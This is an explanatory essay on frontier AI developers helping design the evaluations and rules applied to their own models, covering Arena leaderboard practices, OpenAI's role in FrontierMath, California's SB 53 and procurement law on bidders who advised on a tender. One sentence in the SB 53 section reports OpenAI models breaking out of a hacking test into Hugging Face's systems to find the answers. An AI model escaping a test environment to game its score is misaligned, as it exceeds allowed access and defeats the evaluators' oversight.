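# When frontier AI developers help write the rules used to evaluate them

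## What does it mean for an AI developer to help write its own rules, and why do governments ask?

Companies that train advanced AI models often advise the governments and standards bodies that write the rules for those models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, an announcement from May 2026, describes a small, recent example. Microsoft agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models for national security risks, and with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Microsoft and CAISI will develop shared datasets and workflows for assessing advanced AI systems. Microsoft said these would be used to test its own models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), so the company will help design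 tests that its own models will take.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, used to judge its capability or safety. An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for an evaluation: what it tests, on which items, who runs it and how they score it. The pass mark is the score or finding at which a model counts as meeting a requirement. Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry.

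*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites a Canadian safety rule for dolls and soft toys that shows the difference between a test's protocol and its pass mark. The tester holds a sample of the outer fabric at a 45-degree angle and touches it with a flame. The toy fails if the fabric catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The angle and the flame are part of the protocol, and the times and the distance are the pass mark. A manufacturer with a say over any of these could change which toys reach the shops, even if the broader law ("toys must not be dangerously flammable") stayed the same.

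### The kinds of rule

Rules for AI models come in several forms. The most familiar is the statute, a law passed by a legislature. The most important statute for frontier developers is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply or restrict its model's access to the market. The Act does not specify how to run the evaluation or what result is good enough.

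Legislators mostly leave such detail to technical standards, which explain how to meet a requirement. Specialists write these standards through private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In Europe, the Commission can request a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law behind it. When standards are delayed, a code of practice can fill the gap. The EU published its code for general-purpose models in July 2025. It has 24 signatories, and Meta notably refused to sign (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code as evidence that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

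A test protocol describes how to run the evaluation itself. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft protocol for automated tests of language models, open for comment until 31 March 2026. (NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses CAISI.) The draft is guidance, so developers may ignore it.

Purchasing requirements give companies a financial reason to comply by stating what a government will and will not buy. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a note to companies from the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists executive orders from July 2025, including "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions on the language models that US agencies may buy.

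The lowest-level documents, such as standards and codes of practice, get the least public attention. They should contain numerical thresholds, but often they don't. For accuracy under the AI Act, the European standard offers metrics and general advice on method but no threshold, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The code of practice likewise lets developers choose the evaluation methods they consider appropriate, as long as they justify the choice. Developers therefore set their own pass mark where nobody else has set one.

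### How far a developer can be involved

The weakest form of involvement is the public comment. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency making a rule generally publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal consultations about AI, and businesses formed the largest group, with 709. Agencies also invite comments on non-binding guidance. In August 2026 NIST (2026) asked for views on one such draft, including from organisations experienced in running AI evaluations, and warned that it might release the responses. A company that comments has no control over the text, and its rivals can usually read the comment.

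In a private consultation, officials talk to selected companies out of public view. Stan (2026) reported such talks in July 2026 in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. A month later, the White House went over its framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it had no plans to publish the framework. Companies may give the same advice in private as they would in a public comment, but outsiders cannot respond to it.

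A seat on a drafting committee lets a company propose wording and object to other people's. Most members of the European committee that writes the AI Act's standards come from industry. Hadfield and Clark similarly describe ISO's technical committees as made up mainly of engineers whose employers will adopt the standards. Academics and civil society groups can also join the European committee, but few do because the work takes time and needs funding.

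Lending staff goes further. The borrowed employee works on the rule inside the agency, sees early drafts, hears the objections to them, and usually returns to the company afterwards. A company can also draft the text itself, alone or with officials. The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026 calls for something close to this. It directs several agencies to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers" under which the government can examine powerful models before release.

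The most involved developers design the test or pay for it. Microsoft, for example, works on shared datasets and contributes to MLCommons, a non-profit that produces safety benchmarks. A company that funds a test without writing any of it may still have some influence over whether the test continues.

This ranking is rough, because someone whose public comment an agency copies word for word has more influence than a committee member who stays silent. Governments can also let developers help write only some parts of a rule. Under the June 2026 order, developers help design the framework, but the director of the National Security Agency decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be before the framework applies to it.

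### Why governments ask

Governments have good reasons to want this help, and the first is access. Before release, a model exists only on its developer's computers, so nobody else can test it without the developer's cooperation. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model with its safeguards on may refuse to explain how to build a weapon, and the tester then can't tell whether it could have done so.

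*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a misleading safety evaluation. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for how cheaply anyone can remove such a model's safeguards by training it a little further. The results were therefore a poor guide to the model's real-world danger. The paper proposes that a European taskforce of independent researchers, designed to keep its distance from industry, set the standards for evaluations. But it concludes that the taskforce could succeed only through direct exchange with the developers' own experts. The taskforce would need companies to provide access to the model's internal workings, permission to train it further, versions without safeguards, and the training data or at least a description of it. The data matter because a model that saw the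 test questions during training will score too high, and usually only the developer can check whether it did.

Governments also ask because most of the experts work for the AI companies, which pay more. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against frontier developers, had about 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers and economists. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, employs 30 people to work on roughly one part of the problem, the risks from models that act on their own. A senior technical post at the AI Office has a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's institute pays $126,000 to $175,000 for comparable work, and the European offices of the leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000, before shares.

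Rules that officials write without such knowledge can be useless. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. This is sensible for a machine on a factory floor, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it fits badly with AI agents, which take long series of actions with little supervision, because some of those actions are irreversible and there may be no safe state to return to. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before such agents were in wide use, and developers might not have foreseen the problem then either, but they would very likely have noticed it sooner than officials. The Act's basic terms are also hard to apply. In one expert-led study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40 percent could not be placed with confidence in the Act's risk categories.

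A bad rule can also do harm. Paskov and colleagues warn that a standard which locks in current methods while the field is so young may block better ones, discourage new evaluators when there are already too few, and lead people to believe the risk is being managed when it isn't. A government gains little from staying independent of developers if it then writes a poor test.

Officials and companies have both made this case in public. In July 2025 the Trump administration pledged to work with technology companies on vetting their models for national security risks. The June 2026 order states a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector". CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said in May that the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would help his office scale up its work. Microsoft argued in its announcement that testing for national security risks has to be a joint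 effort because the government institutes and the agencies around them hold expertise nobody else has.

That last point limits the argument from expertise. Developers know their models and how to get the most out of them, but they don't necessarily know what a weapons scientist or a spy agency would worry about. Nor do companies always share what they know. Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses, and that universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This is limited evidence about frontier developers, since the business group includes many other companies, and a company's most useful knowledge may be something it has never published. But an agency that relied on written comments for its evidence would have got most of it from commenters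 other than businesses.

Expertise also settles only some of the questions in a rule. Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, accept that governments lack the technical detail they need, but object to leaving the rules to industry bodies. They compare AI with steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on American riverboats until a private institute wrote safety standards in 1836. Engineers could be left to write those standards because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, whereas people disagree about how much unfairness or danger to accept from an AI system in return for its benefits. An engineer can explain what a test measures and how reliable it is, but has no special authority over where to set the pass mark.

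### The adviser is also the examinee

A company that advises on a test it will later take has an interest in the result, and the worry is that what it learns or suggests may help it pass. Public procurement law has long had rules for the same situation, when a bidder has helped prepare the tender, and there is a large literature on regulatory capture in other industries.

None of this requires anyone to behave badly. Microsoft says it will apply what it learns from the two institutes to how it designs, tests and deploys its systems. That should make its products safer, which is a good reason for the partnership, but it also gives Microsoft an advantage over developers that did not take part. Engineers recommend the tests they already run because they have seen them work, and their own models will tend to do well on those tests. They are also unlikely to propose a test for a failure they never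 thought of while building a model.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, makes the harsher charge that large technology firms promote their internal practices as standards, knowing that competitors with different designs or less money will struggle to comply. Those competitors would struggle even if the large firms didn't know this.

Even when a company acts in good faith, an agency that cannot write a workable test without its help will find it hard to tell which parts of that help are slanted. The company's engineers believe what they are telling the agency, so they may not be able to tell either.

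## How can helping to write a test make it easier to pass?

A developer that advises on a test can improve its chances of passing by influencing which models must take it, what it measures, where the pass mark is set and who runs it. It can also gain by seeing the questions early, by asking for requirements that will cost its rivals more to meet, or by having its own document adopted as the standard. Most measurements of these effects come from public benchmarks, which are shared sets of test items with a scoring method, because outsiders can count the questions and votes there and can count much less in government tests.

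### Which models the test covers

A company doesn't have to pass a test if the rule requiring it doesn't cover the company's model. Europe's AI Act sets its threshold by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, includes a revenue threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the law's main duty, publishing a safety plan, applies at $500 million a year. A young company that trains an enormous model on investors' money and sells little could be covered by the European threshold but not the Californian one. Any company that officials consult about such a threshold can quickly work out whether each proposal would cover it and its rivals, while the officials may see only a choice between reasonable numbers.

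Removing a model from a leaderboard can also change how the remaining models rank. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and sets the probability that model i beats model j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). This method can rank two models that have never been compared directly by using opponents they share, but it assumes that the kind of question stays the same. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models answering a mix of questions that shifted from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through produced a different ranking from leaving it in.

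On the real site, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 89 percent of fully open-source models and 80 percent of proprietary ones. That gap is modest, and nobody has shown that a company asked for it. The researchers suspect that some of the site's problems built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large providers.

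### What the test measures and what it leaves out

Any test covers only a small part of what a model can do, and it favours models that are strong in that part. Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, and the site limits a question to 12,000 characters, so long documents rarely appear. In one release of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Nobody planned that imbalance, but a company that knows what visitors like to ask can prepare for those questions.

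Funding also affects what gets tested. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to supply the money and some technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI already wanted to test mathematics, so OpenAI did not pick the subject. But a benchmark without funding may never be made, and a developer has more reason to fund a test of a skill it is proud of than a test that counts its model's dangerous medical answers.

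What a safety test leaves out can matter more than what it includes, as it did when Meta tested Llama 3 without considering that someone could remove its safeguards.

### Where the pass mark sits

A developer usually knows its own model's score before anyone else. If it has already run a test in private, it can propose a pass mark that its model clears, and it can easily defend that number because there is rarely an obviously correct one. For example, it isn't obvious how many hacking tasks out of a hundred a model must complete to count as dangerous. The US order of June 2026 leaves that question to the National Security Agency.

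SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It requires them to be more open about how they define and assess those thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, has a "high" level for cybersecurity risk. Reaching that level triggers extra safeguards but does not by itself stop a release. An adviser who wanted a gentler rule could raise the score that counts as "high" or weaken the consequences of reaching it, and the second change would attract less notice.

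### Who runs the test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had scored just over 25 percent on FrontierMath, in a test OpenAI ran itself. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. In January 2025 Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said his organisation had not yet verified the result, though he personally believed it. He was commenting on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

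A tester can change a score without cheating, by choosing the test's settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the 48 hardest problems. The model solved six problems in each run, but not the same six, and eight in all. Its score is 13 percent if it gets one try and 17 percent if a success on either try counts. Limits on computation also affect scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a procedure that forces a model to submit an answer once it passes 660,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and cuts it off after a million. A model that works best at great length would probably score higher with a larger limit.

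Developers know which settings suit their models, but their incentive to use them depends on what a high score means. On a mathematics benchmark, developers will look for the settings that produce the highest score. On a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, a high score may bring restrictions, so they have less reason to look for those settings.

### Seeing the test early

The best measurements concern early access. Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about two million Arena votes and 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They first examined private testing, in which Arena let companies enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see how each scored, and choose which to release. In a sample of about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025, they identified 27 privately tested models from Meta, which was about to release Llama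 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. They found none from a university.

Testing many variants and publishing the best one raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good. Each model gets a limited number of votes, so its measured strength is its true strength plus some luck. If the measurements vary at all and there are at least two variants, the expected value of the highest measurement is greater than that of any single variant's measurement. A company that publishes its top scorer will therefore, on average, publish a score above that model's true strength.

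To try this on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, published a rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. This is true but doesn't help its case much, because a company that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that error. LMArena's argument about the size of the gain is better. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it shrinks to nothing as new visitors vote on the released model.

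LMArena's operators also dismissed the much larger gain in Singh and colleagues' simulation because it depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The advantage follows from arithmetic, but a company entering near-identical variants probably gains little that lasts. A company whose variants really differ gains more, because it finds out which one voters prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, as a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the operators' first response, and thought the unpublished scores would have given the public some idea of how well each company was doing.

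The second advantage is data, because a company that serves its own model to Arena receives every question visitors ask it. More variants and more appearances therefore bring more questions. When Cohere researchers who co-wrote the paper ran three variants of a model instead of one, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 percent combined.

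LMArena complained that the paper undercounted open models, and put their true share at 40.9 percent. The complaint concerns the paper's figure of under 9 percent, which covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the paper's total is 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider may test variants and that the best models appear more often because visitors prefer them.

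Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model that differed only in whether Arena conversations made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the final training material. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The version with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, the middle version 42.7 percent, and the version with the most Arena data 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, in the same order. The Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-like questions but did not improve MMLU scores.

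LMArena objected that no human voted in this experiment. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged the answers, and the 500 questions never change. Singh and colleagues had already reported a 98.6 percent correlation between rankings on ArenaHard and Arena's human rankings. But that correlation may weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena data, so the experiment gives a poor estimate of the gain on the live site. It does show that training on material from a test can raise a model's score on a similar test. Singh and colleagues think it likely that providers, including Google and OpenAI, train on the Arena data they have, but they offer no direct evidence. Several of them also work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the same leaderboard.

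Arena has since changed some of its rules. A model that was tested privately now carries a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the released version, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. But companies may still test several variants and withdraw them, and receive conversation data to help them improve unreleased models. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time.

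### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The same worry was stronger with FrontierMath because its problems have fixed answers. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them, and Epoch AI may not share those with another company without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI received the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems.

The public learned this in stages. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its funder, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. It had asked beforehand but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement on 20 December, when it added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI, without mentioning who owned the problems or who could see them. In January the LessWrong post complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's part. Tamay Besiroglu of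 Epoch AI apologised there, and the organisation then published the terms and admitted that the contract would have allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several commenters replied that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. A company can run each experimental model on the problems and keep whatever changes raise the score, so the benchmark guides its research without entering the training data. Besiroglu wrote as though the held-out set already existed, but Glazer said that Epoch AI was still building it. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, criticised this inconsistency and objected that OpenAI would own even the statements of the held-out problems. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

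Epoch AI has since gone some way towards this. Of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, it kept 20 entirely to itself. OpenAI could see the other 28 with their solutions. In the easier Tiers 1–3, OpenAI could see all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. If it had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems it could see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give the comparison for two OpenAI models:

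| Model and problem set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. On Tier 4, both models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, which is decent evidence against the crudest kind of misuse, memorising the answers. It is only weak evidence against the kind the commenters described. A company that used the visible problems to guide its research would make its models better at hard mathematics in general, so they would improve on both groups alike. The held-out problems may also happen to be easier.

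Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they start work, and its results page now has a notice about OpenAI's role. In June 2026 it also corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems. Until then, only OpenAI could compare its models' rejected answers with the official solutions. Being able to do that before a test is useful even to a company that never trains on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on Tier 4, so the benchmark has little left to measure.

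### Requirements that cost rivals more

A company can also gain from a test that it finds hard, if its competitors find it harder. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs testers, lawyers and secure computers however many customers it has. A requirement costing $10 million a year would take 2 percent of revenue from a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but 0.1 percent from a company with $10 billion in revenue.

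In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, a year after lobbying against the bill. One expert told Fortune that a stricter law might protect the company's head start by hindering competitors, though the request might also reflect a real wish to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI had another reason to look responsible. KQED reported that in July its models had broken out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after reasoning that the test's answers might be there.

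The suspicion is plausible but hard to test, because OpenAI's request would look the same whether the company wanted safety, protection from competitors or a better reputation. As long as the law keeps its revenue threshold, the smallest start-ups do not have to publish a plan, and the extra cost would fall on companies that can afford a compliance department. A stricter law would do more to shut out newcomers if it lowered or removed the threshold.

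### The company's own document as the yardstick

SB 53 goes furthest in letting companies set the standards they must meet. It requires a large developer to write, carry out and publish a framework for managing the catastrophic risks of its most capable models, but a company can meet this requirement by following a weak framework. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and a company that breaks it can face penalties running into millions of dollars.

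OpenAI's opposition to the bill suggests that the industry did not write it for itself. The California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors. The design owes more to an expert report for the state that stressed transparency and reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill after the final report came out, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 1047 was a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

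There is a good argument for letting each company write its own framework. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict a catastrophe, and a test fixed in statute would soon go out of date, as Europe's "stop" button did. Each company knows its own systems and can change its framework as they change. Publication lets outsiders compare the frameworks and embarrass the company with the weakest one, and the state learns what is practical before it prescribes anything. Most importantly, the law turns voluntary promises, which companies could once quietly drop, into legal duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that supporters describe the law as a first step.

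In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because the model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk, the framework required safeguards against it deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI gave this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

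OpenAI may well have meant this all along. But a company that writes a rule, finds it ambiguous and explains it on the day it releases the model in question has an advantage that other regulated companies lack. California's attorney general could still argue for a different reading. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". They may also change the plan as they go. This gives a careful company a reason to write vaguely, because it is much easier to show that a company has broken a precise promise.

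### Calling an evaluation a standard

A company that writes its own evaluation gains more if officials treat the result as settled. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that the word "standard" encourages officials to do so. People trust technical standards like ISO's because experts in the subject agree on them, usually under rules about voting and who takes part. In most industries, a test then checks whether a product meets the agreed standard. They argue that in AI the evaluation comes first. Companies and laboratories release their own evaluations, often without consulting anyone, and people then talk about them as if they were standards.

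Abdu and Jacobs argue that treating evaluations as standards changes who counts as an expert, because whoever writes an evaluation then seems qualified to set standards. A company that publishes tests for election misinformation or child safety begins to look like an authority on elections and children, and specialists in consumer protection or civil rights lose ground to AI engineers. Abdu and Jacobs point to OpenAI's claim to be "creating industry-wide standards to protect children", and to the American AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 with evaluations at the centre of its work. A company can also choose the evaluations that make it look good, because there are many competing ones and little agreement about which suits which purpose.

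Abdu and Jacobs add that the comparison can help put off regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was far less developed than the testing of cars and planes, and asked for money to improve it. They read this as a case for delay that also keeps technical people in charge. The passage they quote also supports a milder reading, since Amodei was right that the tests were immature, and a law that relies on bad tests may achieve little.

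Abdu and Jacobs base their argument on official documents, company statements and other scholars' work. They do not measure whether officials ask fewer questions about a test when someone calls it a standard. The contrast with real standards is also less sharp than it seems, because companies dominate many of the committees that write those too. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge this, and mention firms that have pushed for complicated standards to keep competitors out. They don't think better procedures alone would remove the politics from AI evaluation, but they want governments to agree on a standard first, with the public and relevant specialists taking part, and then choose the evaluation. A developer could still help build the test, but others would already have decided its purpose.

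## What does procurement law do with a bidder who helped prepare the tender?

A public body buying something complicated often needs a supplier's advice on what to request, and that supplier may then want the contract. The term for this in procurement law, the rules on how governments buy goods and services, is prior involvement. European law is meant to remove the adviser's advantage so that the adviser can still compete. US federal law more often bars the adviser, but its exceptions allow many advisers to bid.

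### Fabricom and the two dangers

In March 1999 Belgium adopted rules that barred a company from bidding for a public contract if it had carried out research, experiments, studies or development for that contract. Fabricom, a contractor that regularly bid for work in water, energy, transport and telecommunications, asked Belgium's Council of State, a high administrative court, to annul the rules, although no authority had excluded it from a particular tender. The Council of State asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the rules.

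Under the Belgian rules, a company in the same group as the adviser could bid if it showed that it had gained no unfair advantage, and it normally had 12 days to send its evidence. The adviser had no chance to show this, even if it had learned nothing useful.

The European Court of Justice ruled in *Fabricom SA v Belgian State* (2005) that an authority doesn't have to treat a bidder that helped prepare the tender like any other bidder. The Court reasoned that such a bidder may write a better bid because of what it learned about the contract during that work. It may also influence the terms of the contract in its own favour, "without even intending to do so" (full judgment reprinted in Gjørtler's course materials, *Public Procurement*).

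The Court still rejected the Belgian rules because they gave the adviser no way to prove that neither problem had arisen. Automatic exclusion would sometimes remove a bidder who posed no risk to competition, so it went further than equal treatment required. Fabricom and the Austrian and Finnish governments had argued that a case-by-case check would protect the other bidders just as well.

The Belgian court also asked whether the answer would change if the rules covered only private companies or only paid advisers. The Court replied that such a limit would violate the principle of equal treatment, because it would exempt others who had done the same preparatory work. Under European law, free advice can therefore cause the same problem as paid advice.

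It is much less clear how a company can prove it gained nothing. Philippe Léger, the advocate general who gave the Court an independent opinion on the case, thought it "virtually impossible" to stop the adviser from benefiting from its information and experience. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes him in *Prior involvement of candidates or tenderers under Reg. 41* and adds that the adviser's right to defend itself depends in practice on how an authority defines distorted competition. Almost no adviser can clear itself if any extra knowledge counts as distortion, but almost all can if only a decisive advantage counts.

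### Article 41 of the 2014 directive

EU lawmakers turned the Fabricom compromise into Article 41 of Directive 2014/24/EU, headed *Prior involvement of candidates or tenderers*. It covers any bidder that advised the authority or helped prepare the procedure in some other way, and any bidder related to such a company. It makes no difference whether the advice came through a formal market consultation. The authority must do the following:

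1. Give the other bidders the relevant information that the adviser exchanged with the authority, or that came out of the adviser's work.
2. Set a deadline that leaves them enough time to use it.
3. Before excluding the adviser, let it try to prove that its involvement cannot distort competition.
4. Exclude it only if nothing else can secure equal treatment.
5. Record these measures in its report on the procurement.

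Sharing information with rival bidders and giving them enough time to bid deal fairly well with the adviser's extra knowledge, but do much less about a specification the adviser wrote that suits its own product. Rivals who receive every email behind that specification still have to bid on it, though they may at least notice the bias in time to complain.

Sanchez-Graells doubts that formal checks, such as asking whether the adviser kept its advisory and bidding teams apart, catch much. He would examine the adviser's bid itself, asking whether a competent bidder could have written it from the information the authority shared and in the time allowed. He would also ask whether the adviser met a specification that hardly anyone else met, or scored far better than the other bidders. If the answers point to an advantage, he would reject the bid unless the adviser had a convincing explanation. He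 admits that comparing scores can punish a company for being better than its rivals. His method also fails if the adviser hides its involvement.

### A swimming hall in Lahti

A Finnish case tested these rules. In 2017 the city of Lahti invited bids to renovate a swimming hall. The company Suomen kylpyläsuunnittelu had drawn the technical plans, and it also helped the city choose among the bids. Its sister company, Suomen allaslaite, won the contract, and the second-placed bidder appealed.

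In June 2019, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on a tender in which a design company had worked on the plans and its sister company had bid. *KHO 2019:85*, a commentary from Chaire DCP, a public contracts research group at the University of Lyon 3, explains the ruling. The court accepted the design company's work on the plans, because all bidders had received the technical details and nobody had proved that the sister company knew anything more. But it objected to two of the design company's staff helping to judge the bids. Their shared economic interest with a bidder cast doubt on the process, whether or not they had changed the result.

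The losing bidder got nothing, because the city had already signed the contract and Finnish law allowed compensation only if the bidder would probably have won a properly run competition. The court reasoned that the city should have kept the two people out of the evaluation rather than the sister company out of the competition, in which case the same bid would still have won.

The court's approach to the plans is less convincing. The losing bidder had complained that the plans were so general that the winner could offer a low price and charge for extra work later. Giving every bidder the same vague plans doesn't answer that complaint, which was about the terms. Chaire DCP also argues that the court put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In its view, under Fabricom an adviser is presumed to have an advantage, and the adviser's side must disprove it. On that approach, the winner would probably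 have had to drop out, and the losing bidder might have won the contract. The European Court didn't go quite that far in Fabricom. It said that an adviser "may" have an advantage and must have a chance to show otherwise, but it didn't say who should win when neither side can prove its case. This will often happen, because the adviser's company holds most of the evidence.

### British law and the European reform

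The UK copied Article 41 into regulation 41 of its Public Contracts Regulations 2015. *Prior involvement of candidates or tenderers*, the government's Procurement Pathway guidance on that regulation, advises buyers to keep a solid record of their decisions and refers them to section 16 of the Procurement Act 2023, on "preliminary market engagement". Like Article 41, section 16 says a buyer must first take steps to prevent an unfair advantage, then exclude the supplier if the advantage is unavoidable.

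In 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2014 directives with a single regulation. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* presents consultation with suppliers as a standard way to prepare a purchase, with safeguards against distorted competition. The Commission also cites a finding by the European Court of Auditors that competition for public contracts fell over the past decade and single-bidder tenders became more common. Excluding an adviser hurts the buyer more when few other companies want the work, so this trend is a reason to correct the adviser's advantage rather than exclude the adviser.

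### Three conflicts in US law

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most US federal purchasing, contains rules on organisational conflicts of interest. These conflicts arise from a company's other work or relationships, rather than from an individual official's private interests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, hears protests from companies that think an agency ran a competition unfairly. Its decision in *L-3 Services, Inc* (2009) divides organisational conflicts of interest into three groups.

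Unequal access to information arises when a firm sees non-public information while working on one government contract and could use it to win another. Biased ground rules arise when a firm has in some sense set the terms of a competition that it then enters, for example by writing the specification. Impaired objectivity arises when a firm's work for the government could require it to evaluate itself. The European Court had described versions of the first two conflicts in Fabricom, and the Lahti evaluators had the third kind.

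Section 9.505-2 of the FAR's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026) covers biased ground rules. A contractor that writes the complete specification for an existing kind of product may not supply that product, even as a subcontractor, for a reasonable period, which must last at least as long as the first production contract. The rule for work statements, which describe the job a contractor must do, also covers a contractor that only helps to write one, or that provides material leading "directly, predictably, and without delay" to one. Both rules exist because the contractor could favour its own products.

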